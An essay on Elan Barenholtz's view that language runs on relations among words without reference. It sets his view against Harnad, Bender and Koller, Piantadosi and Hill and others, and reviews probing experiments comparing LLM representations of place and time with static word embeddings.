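# Elan Barenholtz on meaning without grounding: language as a self-contained system

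## What Barenholtz claims about words and the world

Elan Barenholtz, a cognitive scientist at Florida Atlantic University, argues that language works through the relations between words and needs no link to the world. His evidence comes mainly from large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to continue a sequence of words by training on very large amounts of text. He thinks their success reveals a property that language always had and that human speech also depends on.

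Barenholtz trained as an experimental psychologist and began by studying how people see and recognise objects, according to the page *Elan Barenholtz* on the website of the MPCR Lab, which he co-founded. In that field he learned to think of the mind as a device that uses the senses to infer what is in the world. He describes what changed his view in Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, an undated conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, available as a machine-made transcript. When he realised that LLMs do nothing but produce text one piece at a time, he had what he calls an epiphany that language continues itself without any inference about an outside world.

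Since then, Barenholtz has made most of his case outside journals. In *This totally nails it* (2025), the blogger Deric Bownds reposted an early and rather literary version from Barenholtz's Substack newsletter, with the line "Language runs in us—on us—but it's not us." A long interview with the podcaster Curt Jaimungal followed in June 2025, and on 19 May 2026 the website iai News published Barenholtz's essay *LLMs show language does not describe reality*. These pieces differ in tone and sometimes in substance, so anyone testing the argument has to piece it together first.

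### Reference and grounding

Barenholtz claims that language works even with the symbol grounding problem unsolved. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave that name to the problem of how a system of symbols could become connected to things in the world. Most people suppose that the word "milk", for example, picks out a certain white liquid. Philosophers call this relation between a word and a thing reference, and grounding is whatever connects the two. A toddler hears "milk" while drinking some, learns how it looks and tastes, and later points at the right carton.

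Writers use "grounding" for quite different things. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) distinguishes several, including a representation's link to things in the world, its link to sensory or motor representations in the mind, and its link to other linguistic representations. An LLM plainly has links of the last kind and little else. When Barenholtz calls language "ungrounded", he is denying the links that lead out of language, and "grounding" here refers only to those links.

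### How a language model continues a text

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The probability of "paint it red" is the probability of starting with "paint", times the probability of "it" after "paint", times the probability of "red" after "paint it". In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. To generate text, the program uses the computed probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in, a process called autoregression.

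The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds equally for a sequence of weather readings, so it contains no theory of language. The important point is that a model trained only on text gets the factors on the right-hand side from text. Barenholtz even objects to saying that the model "predicts" the next word. He told Levin that prediction assumes something external that the system is trying to match, whereas he thinks the model only works out how the sequence should continue.

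To compute anything at all, the network needs numbers in place of words. Each token gets an embedding, a list of numbers that places it nearer to some tokens than to others. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, describe the simplest relatives of this technique, which just count how often words occur near one another. Suppose a program counts, in a small invented corpus, how often "red", "orange" and "far" appear near three other words:

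| | near "blood" | near "paint" | near "road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| orange | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| far | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row now serves as a crude embedding. The usual measure of how alike two rows are is cosine similarity, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. With counts like these, it runs from 0 (no neighboring words in common) to 1 (the same neighboring words in the same proportions).

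- For red and orange: (6×1 + 8×9 + 1×1) / (√101 × √83) = 79 / 91.6 = 0.86.
- For red and far: (6×0 + 8×1 + 1×9) / (√101 × √82) = 17 / 91.0 = 0.19.

So the arithmetic puts "red" close to "orange" and a long way from "far", although nothing in the numbers is coloured or distant. Both results would stay the same if someone replaced every word in the corpus with a nonsense string.

In the iai essay, Barenholtz says that an LLM knows nothing of redness and has only the position of the word "red" relative to "orange", "blood", "firetruck", "angry", "stop" and every other word. "There is no content at the address," he writes. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) traces the idea of describing a word by its relations to other words to the linguist J. R. Firth's 1957 remark that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". He adds that the simple version of this idea is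 weak, because a static word embedding gives "sharp" the same numbers in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit", while an LLM adjusts its numbers to the context.

In a real corpus, "red" appears near "blood" because people have seen blood. The arithmetic in the toy table never uses that fact, but the counts would be different without it. Much of the dispute over Barenholtz's claim is about how much this dependence on experience matters.

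### The self-predicting tablets

Barenholtz opens the iai essay with a thought experiment. Archaeologists dig up clay tablets covered in squiggles from a lost civilisation. They have no bilingual text, and the language has no living descendant. Then somebody produces an algorithm that correctly derives the right side of every tablet from the left. That would be an extraordinary discovery about the squiggles, but people would still ask, "what do the symbols mean?" Barenholtz then replaces the tablets with the internet and the algorithm with an LLM.

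Barenholtz calls what the algorithm has found "autogenerative". He told Levin that data are autogenerative when their own distributional structure (which items occur with which others, and in what order) is enough to generate more data of the same kind. A finite corpus can therefore yield unlimited new sentences that still count as the language. An abstract for a talk he gave at the Wolfram Institute distinguishes autogeneration, a static property of the corpus, from autoregression, a process that exploits this property one token after another. Other processes might also work. He says that diffusion, in which a model fills in many tokens at once, would still draw on the same structure. His claim about language therefore doesn't depend on present models generating text from left to right, though he does think that people talk that way.

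The same abstract adds that an autogenerative system has to be "non-Markovian", which means that what comes next depends on the accumulated past and not just on a fixed local neighbourhood. For example, in "the keys that my brother left on the boat are", the verb agrees with a noun eight words back, and a program that looks only at the last two or three words will get it wrong. But the condition really amounts to a requirement that the system use a long stretch of the past, because an LLM with a maximum context length also works within a fixed window, though a very large one, and so is strictly speaking Markovian too.

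### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. LLMs generate coherent language from distributional structure alone. (Observation, apart from the word "alone".)
2. That structure is therefore sufficient for generating language. (Follows directly, if the observation holds as stated.)
3. The structure belongs to language and not to the transformer, the network design that most LLMs use. (Inference.)
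4. Language therefore needs no reference. (Inference.)
5. Human language probably runs the same way. (Inference, and the boldest.)

Reading the models' output is enough to confirm that they write coherent text, but not that they do it from word relations alone. A network trained to continue text might build a world model, an internal representation of how things outside it are arranged, and use it to choose words. Barenholtz denies that the network needs one, and has run experiments on the evidence that others offer for world models. A smaller difficulty is that companies also train their chatbots on people's ratings of the answers, and often on images, so the commercial products don't learn from text alone.

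Language models show that distributional structure is enough to produce fluent, relevant and often correct text. People also use language to name babies and warn each other about a hot stove, and it takes further argument to show that distributional structure is enough for these uses too.

Barenholtz thinks the structure that transformers learn is already in the data. He told Levin that they are like jello, which takes the shape of the mould it is poured into. He admits that the models might instead devise their own scheme for prediction. He rejects this partly because transformers in his small experiments failed on sequences that follow an external rule, such as the Fibonacci numbers, and partly because he thinks no search could have found such a scheme if the data hadn't already contained it. This seems only half right. A learner can only find regularities that are there, but counting programs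 had the same sort of text to work with for decades and never held a conversation, so the learner must contribute something. Barenholtz's argument may only require that the structure was in the data, however much the learner contributes.

Bishop and Cowley (2026), in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*, accept most of what Barenholtz says about LLMs, but they hold that the structure the models have revealed belongs to an archive, the traces left by past speaking and writing, rather than to language itself. They follow the linguist Roy Harris, for whom language is the activity of particular people in particular situations and any text is only its residue. If the structure belongs to the archive, nothing follows directly about what goes on in a speaker who is adding to it.

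Barenholtz moves between a weaker and a stronger denial of reference. The weaker is that a system can produce language without consulting the things its words are about, and LLMs are good evidence for it. The stronger appears in the conversation with Levin, where he says that language not only doesn't need reference but "can't have that" if it runs on next-token generation, because there is no room for any other mechanism to generate the words. Here he treats reference as a competing mechanism for producing words. Philosophers have mostly thought of it as a relation between a word and a thing, which could hold however the word was produced. A printing press can print a map of Norway without any contact with Norway, and the result is still a map of Norway. LLM output may not be like the map, but a lack of contact with things doesn't settle whether its words refer to them.

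Barenholtz defends the step from models to people most clearly in his replies to readers of his newsletter. He argues first from sufficiency, meaning that language contains everything needed for its own generation. If language really relied on something else, such as syntax or grounding, he says this sufficiency would be "unaccounted for" and extremely surprising. He adds evidence from studies of human speech. He also told Levin that brains probably had machinery for continuing sequences long before there were words, since such an ability is unlikely to have appeared from nothing.

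This is an argument to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Phillip Hart, a reader commenting on the iai essay, offered one rival. He argued that children learn words by hearing them applied to things, starting with "mummy" and "daddy", and that the patterns LLMs exploit grow out of that use. On this account, we should expect to find structure in the corpus, because speakers who share a world and talk about it would leave a record full of regularities. A powerful enough learner could continue that record without ever having shared the world. Both explanations predict the success of LLMs, so Barenholtz needs some other reason to prefer his.

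He also varies in how much he claims on this point. He told one Substack reader that "Human language is also an LLM", which lives alongside a feeling, animal intelligence. But in a passage of the iai essay that Bishop and Cowley quote, he writes that "it's not that the brain is literally an LLM" and proposes only that the brain too may exploit the structure already present in language. This more cautious version is easier to defend, and it allows that the brain may exploit other things at the same time, including what the speaker can see.

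### How perception gets in

Barenholtz accepts that people talk about what is in front of them. His example to Levin was the remark "Hey, there's Michael Levin", made on seeing him. "I'm not saying that language is just running on its own," Barenholtz said. He argues that perception acts on language as a prompt acts on a chatbot.

He has in mind models that accept pictures as well as text. Typically, one network turns the picture into lists of numbers, and another component converts these into the same format as word embeddings. They then sit in the input sequence as if they were text, and the language model continues from there, token by token. Barenholtz thinks something similar happens in people. The visual system works in its own format and passes information to the language system, which then proceeds by its own logic. Jaimungal's outline of his interview with Barenholtz, *The Theory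 That Shatters Language Itself*, describes perception as analog and language as symbolic.

When a driver sees a traffic light and says "it's red", the traditional account is that the driver says "red" because the word names the colour they see. On Barenholtz's account, seeing the light changes the context, and "red" continues the sequence in that context.

This is a neat answer to the charge that he has cut language off from the world, but it limits what he can claim. If red lights reliably lead to "red" and green lights to "green", then there is a reliable causal path from the colour to the word, and many people would call that path grounding. In artificial systems, engineers also usually have to train the converting component on pictures paired with captions, and so on words matched with things. Barenholtz can still claim that the connection to the world lies at the border of the language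 system and that the workings inside never refer to the world. That claim is interesting, but much milder than saying that language has nothing to do with the world.

### Two readings of the claim

Does Barenholtz think that words have meaning? He gives two answers.

Barenholtz sometimes denies that words have meaning, at least in the traditional sense. He told Levin that words don't mean anything, "or not in the way we've historically thought about it". He added that people think the word "red" picks out a color, but that language doesn't need it to. In the iai essay, he writes that an embedding has "no meaning stored inside". The publicity for the Jaimungal interview, Theories of Everything's *Elan Barenholtz* (2025), also refers to AI's "meaning‑free mastery of language". On this reading, fluent speakers are under the illusion that their words have meaning.

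Elsewhere he accepts that language has meaning but explains it differently. According to the summary at the head of the iai essay, meaning arises through "language's generative role in producing further language, imagery, and, ultimately, coordinated human action". On this reading, a word's meaning is what it brings about. Some philosophers have long held a related view, that a word's meaning is its conceptual role, the part it plays among other words and thoughts. Barenholtz extends that role to mental images and bodily movements. Near the end of the essay is the slogan "Language doesn't mean; it does", which Bishop quotes in a comment beneath it. The slogan supports both readings, since its first half denies that language has meaning and its second half describes what he elsewhere says meaning consists in.

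His example of the chair belongs to the second reading. On the traditional view, the sentence "there is a chair in the living room" describes a state of affairs and is true if the chair is there. Barenholtz observes that the sentence has no unique continuation, because what comes next depends on the context. Bishop and Cowley add that the listener may move the chair, take note of it, or ask why it matters. They also report that he places such sentences in a larger loop, which he describes as "conditions beget conditions". Language sets up conditions, the conditions give rise to imagery, the listener's brain compares the imagery with what the eyes see, and action follows.

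A critic has to argue differently against each of the two readings. If words have no meaning beyond their places among other words, the critic only has to show that something else fixes what at least some of them are about. If meaning is a role that includes imagery, perception and action, that isn't enough, because the world is already part of the account. Suppose the listener goes to the living room to fetch the chair and finds none. The room doesn't match what the listener imagined, and what is in the room determines whether the imagery was right. A defender of reference will say that this check is most of what people meant by saying that "chair" refers to chairs. Barenholtz can reply that the check happens outside language, between imagery and vision, and that the sentence only prompted it. Whether that reply works depends on where language stops, and a language model trained only on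 text can't make this check.

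## Philosophical arguments for and against meaning without reference

Stevan Harnad drew the opposite lesson from a case much like that of Barenholtz's archaeologists. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. They look up one string of characters, find another, look that up, and so on. An adult might just manage it, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad then supposes that the learner has neither, only the dictionary. He calls the result a "merry-go-round" and sees no way off it. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could have meaning within a system that can only explain each symbol with more symbols.

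In Barenholtz's example, archaeologists can continue the text on every tablet and still ask what the squiggles mean. Harnad sees that question as the whole problem, but Barenholtz thinks it rests on a mistake about what language is.

### A thousand words, and the rest by definition

Harnad's remedy starts by connecting names to the senses. To tell two horses apart, a person needs something like a copy of the shape each casts on the retina. To call them both "horse", the person must also have learned which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. The name attaches to whatever in the mind detects those features. Names can then combine into descriptions, so somebody who knows "horse" and "stripes" from experience can learn "zebra" from a sentence and recognise the first one they meet.

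Harnad, in *Language writ large*, a 2025 article in the form of a dialogue with GPT-4, describes how his group estimated the number of words that need this treatment. They turned dictionaries into networks, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define, and left out grammatical words such as "not". Then they looked for the smallest set of words from which definitions could reach all the others. Take a dictionary with three entries:

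- big: not small
- small: not big
- huge: very big

Someone who knows either "big" or "small" from experience can work out the other word and "huge". "Big" and "small" are therefore each a smallest set of words from which the rest can be worked out, and "huge" is in neither set. In real dictionaries, the smallest sets contain about 1,000 words. There are many such sets, all within the roughly one-tenth of the dictionary that is left after removing every word that the remaining words can define.

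Harnad warns against reading too much into the number. Lexicographers write for adults, and children probably learn far more words than the minimum by direct acquaintance. They also learn to sort things, such as what to eat and what to avoid, before they can name them. But he insists that some grounding has to come first, because a definition can only pass grounding on to someone who already has some. So in his view an LLM has no grounding at all, however many definitions its corpus contains. A person can still learn a new word from it, because the person supplies the grounding, as the reader of a dictionary does.

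Harnad offers some "hunches" about why ungrounded models still do so well. Although the word "cat" doesn't resemble a cat, the pattern of an enormous number of sentences may resemble the arrangement of the things they are about. Neural networks that learn difficult categories also come to represent members of the same category as more alike and members of different categories as less alike, rather as human perception does. And if Noam Chomsky is right that some sentences break the rules of every language because nobody can think them, every corpus will reflect the limits of human thought. Harnad doesn't test any of these ideas, and he doubts that they would get a model off the merry-go-round. Barenholtz could accept them all, since they concern regularities in language at the scale of a corpus, which is roughly where he also looks for an explanation of the models' success.

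### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned Harnad's worry on language models. (NLU is natural language understanding.) They separate form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, as Bender (2024) restates it in lecture slides, is a relationship between form and something external to language. Their working version is a set of pairs:

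$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A text corpus contains expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a learner given only form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A asks how to build a coconut catapult and, later, how to fight off an attacking bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus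 will now fail to pass as B, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the idea its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by chance). In the short version on one of Bender's slides, a language model haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". There she contrasts this with human conversation, in which people build a shared model of the world.

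The prediction that the octopus would give itself away has failed. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, already noted that LLMs often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult, and the models of 2026 handle far stranger requests. The leading models now also learn from images, so they are no longer a clean test of what can be learned from text alone, but the models of 2023 came fairly close.

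Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, explains how the octopus could succeed by adding two islanders to the story, C and D, who are world-class experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them for long enough could give A good advice without ever having encountered a stick, so it would need different conversations but nothing beyond conversation. Gubelmann also borrows a point from Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), that most people couldn't help A either, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand English.

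Test scores cannot refute Bender and Koller's conceptual claim. Even in Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, where the castaways may never notice the switch, it is tempting to say that the messages mean nothing to the octopus. If meaning is by definition a relation to something outside language, a system without that relation lacks meaning, however well it talks. A critic has to dispute the definition or argue that a learner can get from $E$ to $I$ after all.

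Barenholtz's published position agrees with these critics that an LLM has only relations among words, but it differs from theirs on people. Harnad contrasts the dictionary with its grounded reader, and Bender and Koller contrast the octopus with the human speakers A and B. Barenholtz's view puts A and B in the same position as the octopus with respect to language, except that their eyes and ears supply extra prompts. If he is right, "stochastic parrot" is a much weaker criticism of LLMs, because it describes people too.

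So Barenholtz can't use the success of LLMs against the conceptual claim. If no performance could show that the models have meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, none could show that people lack it. He needs a separate argument that human words don't have the extra relation.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

A friendlier approach is to accept that LLMs lack reference but deny that this matters much. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which couldn't have one. People also once used "morning star" and "evening star" without knowing that both were Venus, so terms with different meanings can share a referent.

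Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or (for intelligent ants) consist of a pheromone. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these cases in advance, but they would all count as stamps because people, or ants, would pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies in its ties to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Piantadosi and Hill compare it to the equation $f = ma$, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. On the same view, an LLM has some of the meaning if its internal states are related to one another in the right way. They think an LLM can learn those relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as astronomers can infer gravity from the moon's path because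 gravity shapes that path.

The examples show that a word can have meaning without a referent. It is less clear whether a whole vocabulary could. Nobody has seen an "aphid-sized accordion", another of their examples, but a reader understands the phrase through "aphid" and "accordion", which do have referents. Harnad's network allows for descriptions like this, which get their meaning from words that people learned some other way. Piantadosi and Hill don't go as far as Barenholtz, though. They call reference "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role, and they agree that an octopus that couldn't tell which object was a coconut would be missing something.

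### Can a model trained on text refer?

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors inside an LLM, its lists of numbers, are about anything outside language, and they call this the vector grounding problem. They think the vectors may be, while Harnad, Bender and Barenholtz all deny that they are. They don't think Harnad's sensory remedy solves the problem, because an image in the head is another representation, and its connection to the world still has to be explained.

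They turn instead to theories that philosophers developed mostly for animals. On these theories, an internal state that represents something must carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. But a representation must also be capable of being wrong, which smoke is not. So evolution or learning must also have selected the state for carrying that information, which gives it a function it can fail to perform.

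LLMs get their information second-hand, from people who wrote about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people get their information about enriched uranium in the same way, and can still talk about uranium. The selection requirement is harder to meet, because choosing the next token is a task about text. Here they appeal to later training on human preferences. People rank a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict the rankings, and the LLM learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The raters look for truth, among other things. Training therefore preserves some internal states because they help the LLM get facts right, which depends on how the world is. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this their most straightforward argument. They say only tentatively that text prediction alone might be enough, most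 plausibly in formal domains such as board games.

Cojocariu replies that the model is connected to the world only through its raters. Frogs whose detectors missed flies went hungry, so the animal that represented the fly was also the one that ate or starved. An LLM gets a number from a rater, who is the one in contact with the world. Cojocariu writes that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air.

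Cojocariu's Mars example is weaker than it looks. He says that the model would change only once the settlers' writing entered a new training corpus, but describing the settlement in the prompt would probably be enough. If the model recommended the walk, its advice would be terribly wrong, which suggests that the advice was about going outside, though he could answer that only the settlers' interpretation gives it that meaning. His point about borrowing is stronger. People who have never encountered uranium have encountered many other things, while a model trained on text gets everything through other people's words. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial difference from living things, but not that it rules out reference.

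Wojciech Kryszak, commenting under their post, worries that their conditions are too easy to meet. He points out that engineers also tune the internal states of ordinary automatic controllers to guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is.

Gubelmann thinks that none of this is needed. He traces Harnad's problem to a theory, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that thinking is manipulating symbols in an unconscious inner language. Nobody uses those symbols in public, so it is a mystery how they could mean anything. English words are different because a community of speakers has norms for using them. That is why "this is a dog" makes a claim and "tkr br drkg" doesn't. LLMs can learn these norms from the patterns they leave in text. He says nothing inside an LLM needs grounding, since it contains vectors and no inner symbols.

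Harnad's 1990 paper excludes neural networks from its definition of a symbol system, though he now applies the symbol grounding problem to LLMs. Gubelmann admits he would have to reconsider his position if there were good reason to think LLMs had an inner language. In 2024 he saw no such reason, partly because LLMs were poor at systematic deduction. They have since become much better at it, which weakens that part of his case.

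The appeal to norms also reintroduces reference. One norm for saying "this is a dog" is that a dog should be present. A model can learn from text which sentences may follow the claim, but not whether a dog is in the room. Gubelmann can accept this because he says that norms establish what words refer to, but Barenholtz can't adopt the argument as easily.

| | Do LLMs refer? | Does meaning need reference? |
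|---|---|---|
| Harnad | No; readers supply the connection | Yes |
| Bender and Koller | No | Yes, or some other link out of language |
| Piantadosi and Hill | They don't claim so | No, it is optional |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Some do, after training on human preferences | Yes, for meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter |
| Cojocariu | No | Not if meaning is just public use |
| Gubelmann | Left open; norms fix what words refer to | No separate link is needed |
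| Barenholtz | No | No, and human language doesn't have it either |

### Producing words without using reference

Barenholtz's stronger denial of reference depends on inferring what a model's words are about from how the model produces them, but these are separate questions, as they are for the printed map of Norway.

The same is true of names. A student who overhears the name "Gödel" can ask who Gödel was, and the question is about Gödel even though the student knows nothing about him. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained such cases by a chain of speakers that leads back to the person who first received the name. Gubelmann reports that Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue similarly that the history of an LLM's training text connects the model's words with things in the world. But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether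 an LLM intends anything. LLM output may therefore not refer, but looking at how the model picks its tokens won't show whether it does.

The inference would be valid with the added premise that a word refers only if its referent helps produce it on that occasion. But people talk about next Tuesday, which hasn't happened and so can't have caused their words. The premise would therefore rule out reference in much human talk, regardless of any evidence from language models. Barenholtz might welcome that result, but he would then be assuming what he set out to show.

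### Swapping the referents

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the relations among words, however many there are, can't fix what each word refers to, though a defender of text-only learning might hope they do. Suppose, for example, that a world contains only a cup, a spoon and a table. The cup is red, and the cup and the spoon are both on the table. We can then reinterpret every word by a systematic swap, in which the spoon takes the cup's place, the table takes the spoon's and the cup takes the table's.

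| Expression | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the cup" | the cup | the spoon |
| "the spoon" | the spoon | the table |
| "the table" | the table | the cup |
| "is red" | true of the cup | true of the spoon |
| "is on" | cup and table; spoon and table | spoon and cup; table and cup |

"The cup is red" is true on both readings, since on the swapped one "the cup" picks out the spoon, and "is red" is true of the spoon. "The spoon is on the table" now concerns the table and the cup, a pair that is on the new list for "is on", so it stays true. "The table is red" stays false. In general, if $\pi$ is the swap and $R$ is a relation such as "is on", then

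$$(a,b)\in R \quad\text{exactly when}\quad (\pi(a),\pi(b))\in \pi(R)$$

Every sentence has the same truth value on both readings, including sentences built with "not", "and" or "every", and every valid inference stays valid. The text is also the same string of words, so a model trained on it would end up with the same weights on either reading.

The philosopher David Lewis replied that words refer to natural groupings of things where they can, and the swapped "is on" is too bizarre a relation to count as natural. Others say that causes determine what a word refers to, so "cup" refers to cups because cups prompt people to say it. Putnam objected that the reference of "cause" could be swapped too. The usual answer is that causation itself fixes reference, whatever anyone calls it. Lewis's reply and the causal one both rely on something besides relations among words. Coelho Mollo and Millière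 reach a similar conclusion about LLMs because structural matches between any two sets of things are very easy to find.

This argument counts against Piantadosi and Hill's claim that "possessing the appropriate relationships allows you to determine the reference" if those relationships hold only among words. They can avoid this problem by counting perception as part of a concept's role, as they seem willing to do. The argument also makes Bender and Koller's claim more precise. A learner might recover much about how intents relate to one another from expressions alone and still not know which intent was which.

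The argument doesn't threaten Barenholtz's position, at least where he denies that words have meaning in the traditional sense, because there he has already given up reference. He could even use it to support his view: if relations are enough for fluent speech but don't fix reference, then fluent speech doesn't require fixed reference. But something else might fix it. On his own account of perception, seeing a red light leads a driver to say "red". By the same mechanism, seeing a cup, and not a spoon, would prompt "cup". That link is enough to favour the ordinary reading over the swapped one, and a causal theorist would call it reference.

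Barenholtz could deny that words refer to things and hold that they have only their places among other words. But this creates a problem for his own thesis. He states in the title of his essay that language does not describe reality, and if the word "language" doesn't refer to language, the title isn't about language. He might reply that the sentence works by changing what readers go on to think and say. But he also offers evidence for it, and it is hard to see what the evidence could support if the sentence describes nothing.

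## Experiments on what text alone contains

Text contains a lot of information about where places are and when people lived, and an LLM can learn much of it from text alone. Researchers disagree about whether the model then has something like a map or only a record of which words go together. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark argued for something like a map in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), and Barenholtz responded with his own experiments in *World Properties without World Models*.

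Gurnee and Tegmark gave the names of places and people to Llama-2, an LLM from Meta, and recorded the network's internal numbers at the end of each name. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads a property from such numbers. Their probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat y = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Here the $x$s are the network's numbers for a name and $\hat y$ is, for example, the predicted latitude. Training finds good weights on some names, and the test uses other names. The score compares the probe's squared errors with those of somebody who always guesses the average, $\bar y$:

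$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Suppose three towns lie at latitudes 10, 40 and 70, and the probe predicts 20, 40 and 60. The squared errors add up to 200, compared with 1,800 for guessing the average, 40, every time, so $R^2$ is about 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 on coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 on year of death. They called what they found "the basic ingredients of a world model".

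### The same probes on static embeddings

Barenholtz suspected that word associations could produce much of this. Writers use similar words about neighbouring places and about people of the same era. So he ran the same kind of probe on three well-known sets of static word embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), which ignore context. He represented each name by the average of its words' embeddings, so no network processed the name. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, and tested on the names they had held out, about 7,000 of each.

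The static embeddings scored 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Barenholtz also looked for words whose closeness to a place name varies with the place's location. Names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue".

An average of word embeddings can't distinguish two towns with the same name, so Barenholtz added Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static embedding for each Wikipedia article. Wikipedia2Vec computes each embedding from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the held-out names that have a Wikipedia2Vec embedding. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller open LLM.

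| | Places: $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: $R^2$ | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
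| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Barenholtz concludes that the article embeddings match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death. On coordinates, they match Pythia only in $R^2$. Pythia's median error is half that of the embeddings, but $R^2$ uses squared errors, so a few very large errors can outweigh many small ones.

The article embeddings also benefit from the work of Wikipedia's editors, who have already decided which Springfield each link leads to, while an LLM has to infer this from the name. Barenholtz acknowledges this and offers the result as an existence proof of what associations can do "once the correct referent is supplied". The best baseline for a theory without reference therefore depends on people having decided what each name refers to. This is a little awkward, though he could reply that a link only leads to more text.

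### Countries, centuries and finer detail

Barenholtz argues that the LLMs' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting. Placing every location at the average position for its true country scores 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude, which beats Llama-2. Knowing only the century of a person's death gives a rounded $R^2$ of 1.00. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only 0.35, and GloVe's at 0.06. In his view, richer word associations would improve the sorting into countries, but a real map should also put places in the right order within them.

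As a control, he compressed Llama-2's thousands of numbers per name to 300, the same as the static embeddings, and its scores hardly fell. In another, he subtracted from Llama-2's numbers everything that a linear formula could predict from the static embeddings. The score on coordinates then dropped from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. So most of the information the probe finds in Llama-2 overlaps with what static embeddings contain.

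Another of his controls supports the map interpretation. Barenholtz removed all linear information about countries from Llama-2's numbers and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its overall score was close to zero, as expected, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the static embeddings could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore holds a fair amount of information about positions within countries, and a linear formula can't recover most of it from static embeddings. The original probe probably missed this information because differences between countries dominate the total error. Richer associations might still explain the result, since people also write differently about the north and south of a country.

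He then held out whole continents, so that a probe trained without African places, for example, had to locate them. $R^2$ was below zero for every set of numbers. When he held out whole periods of history, the static embeddings again scored below zero, but Pythia reached 0.11 and Llama-2 reached 0.19. These scores are poor for a supposed map or timeline, but they don't rule one out, because a probe may fail to extrapolate to a region it wasn't trained on even if the network has that region in the right place.

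### Pain and emotion

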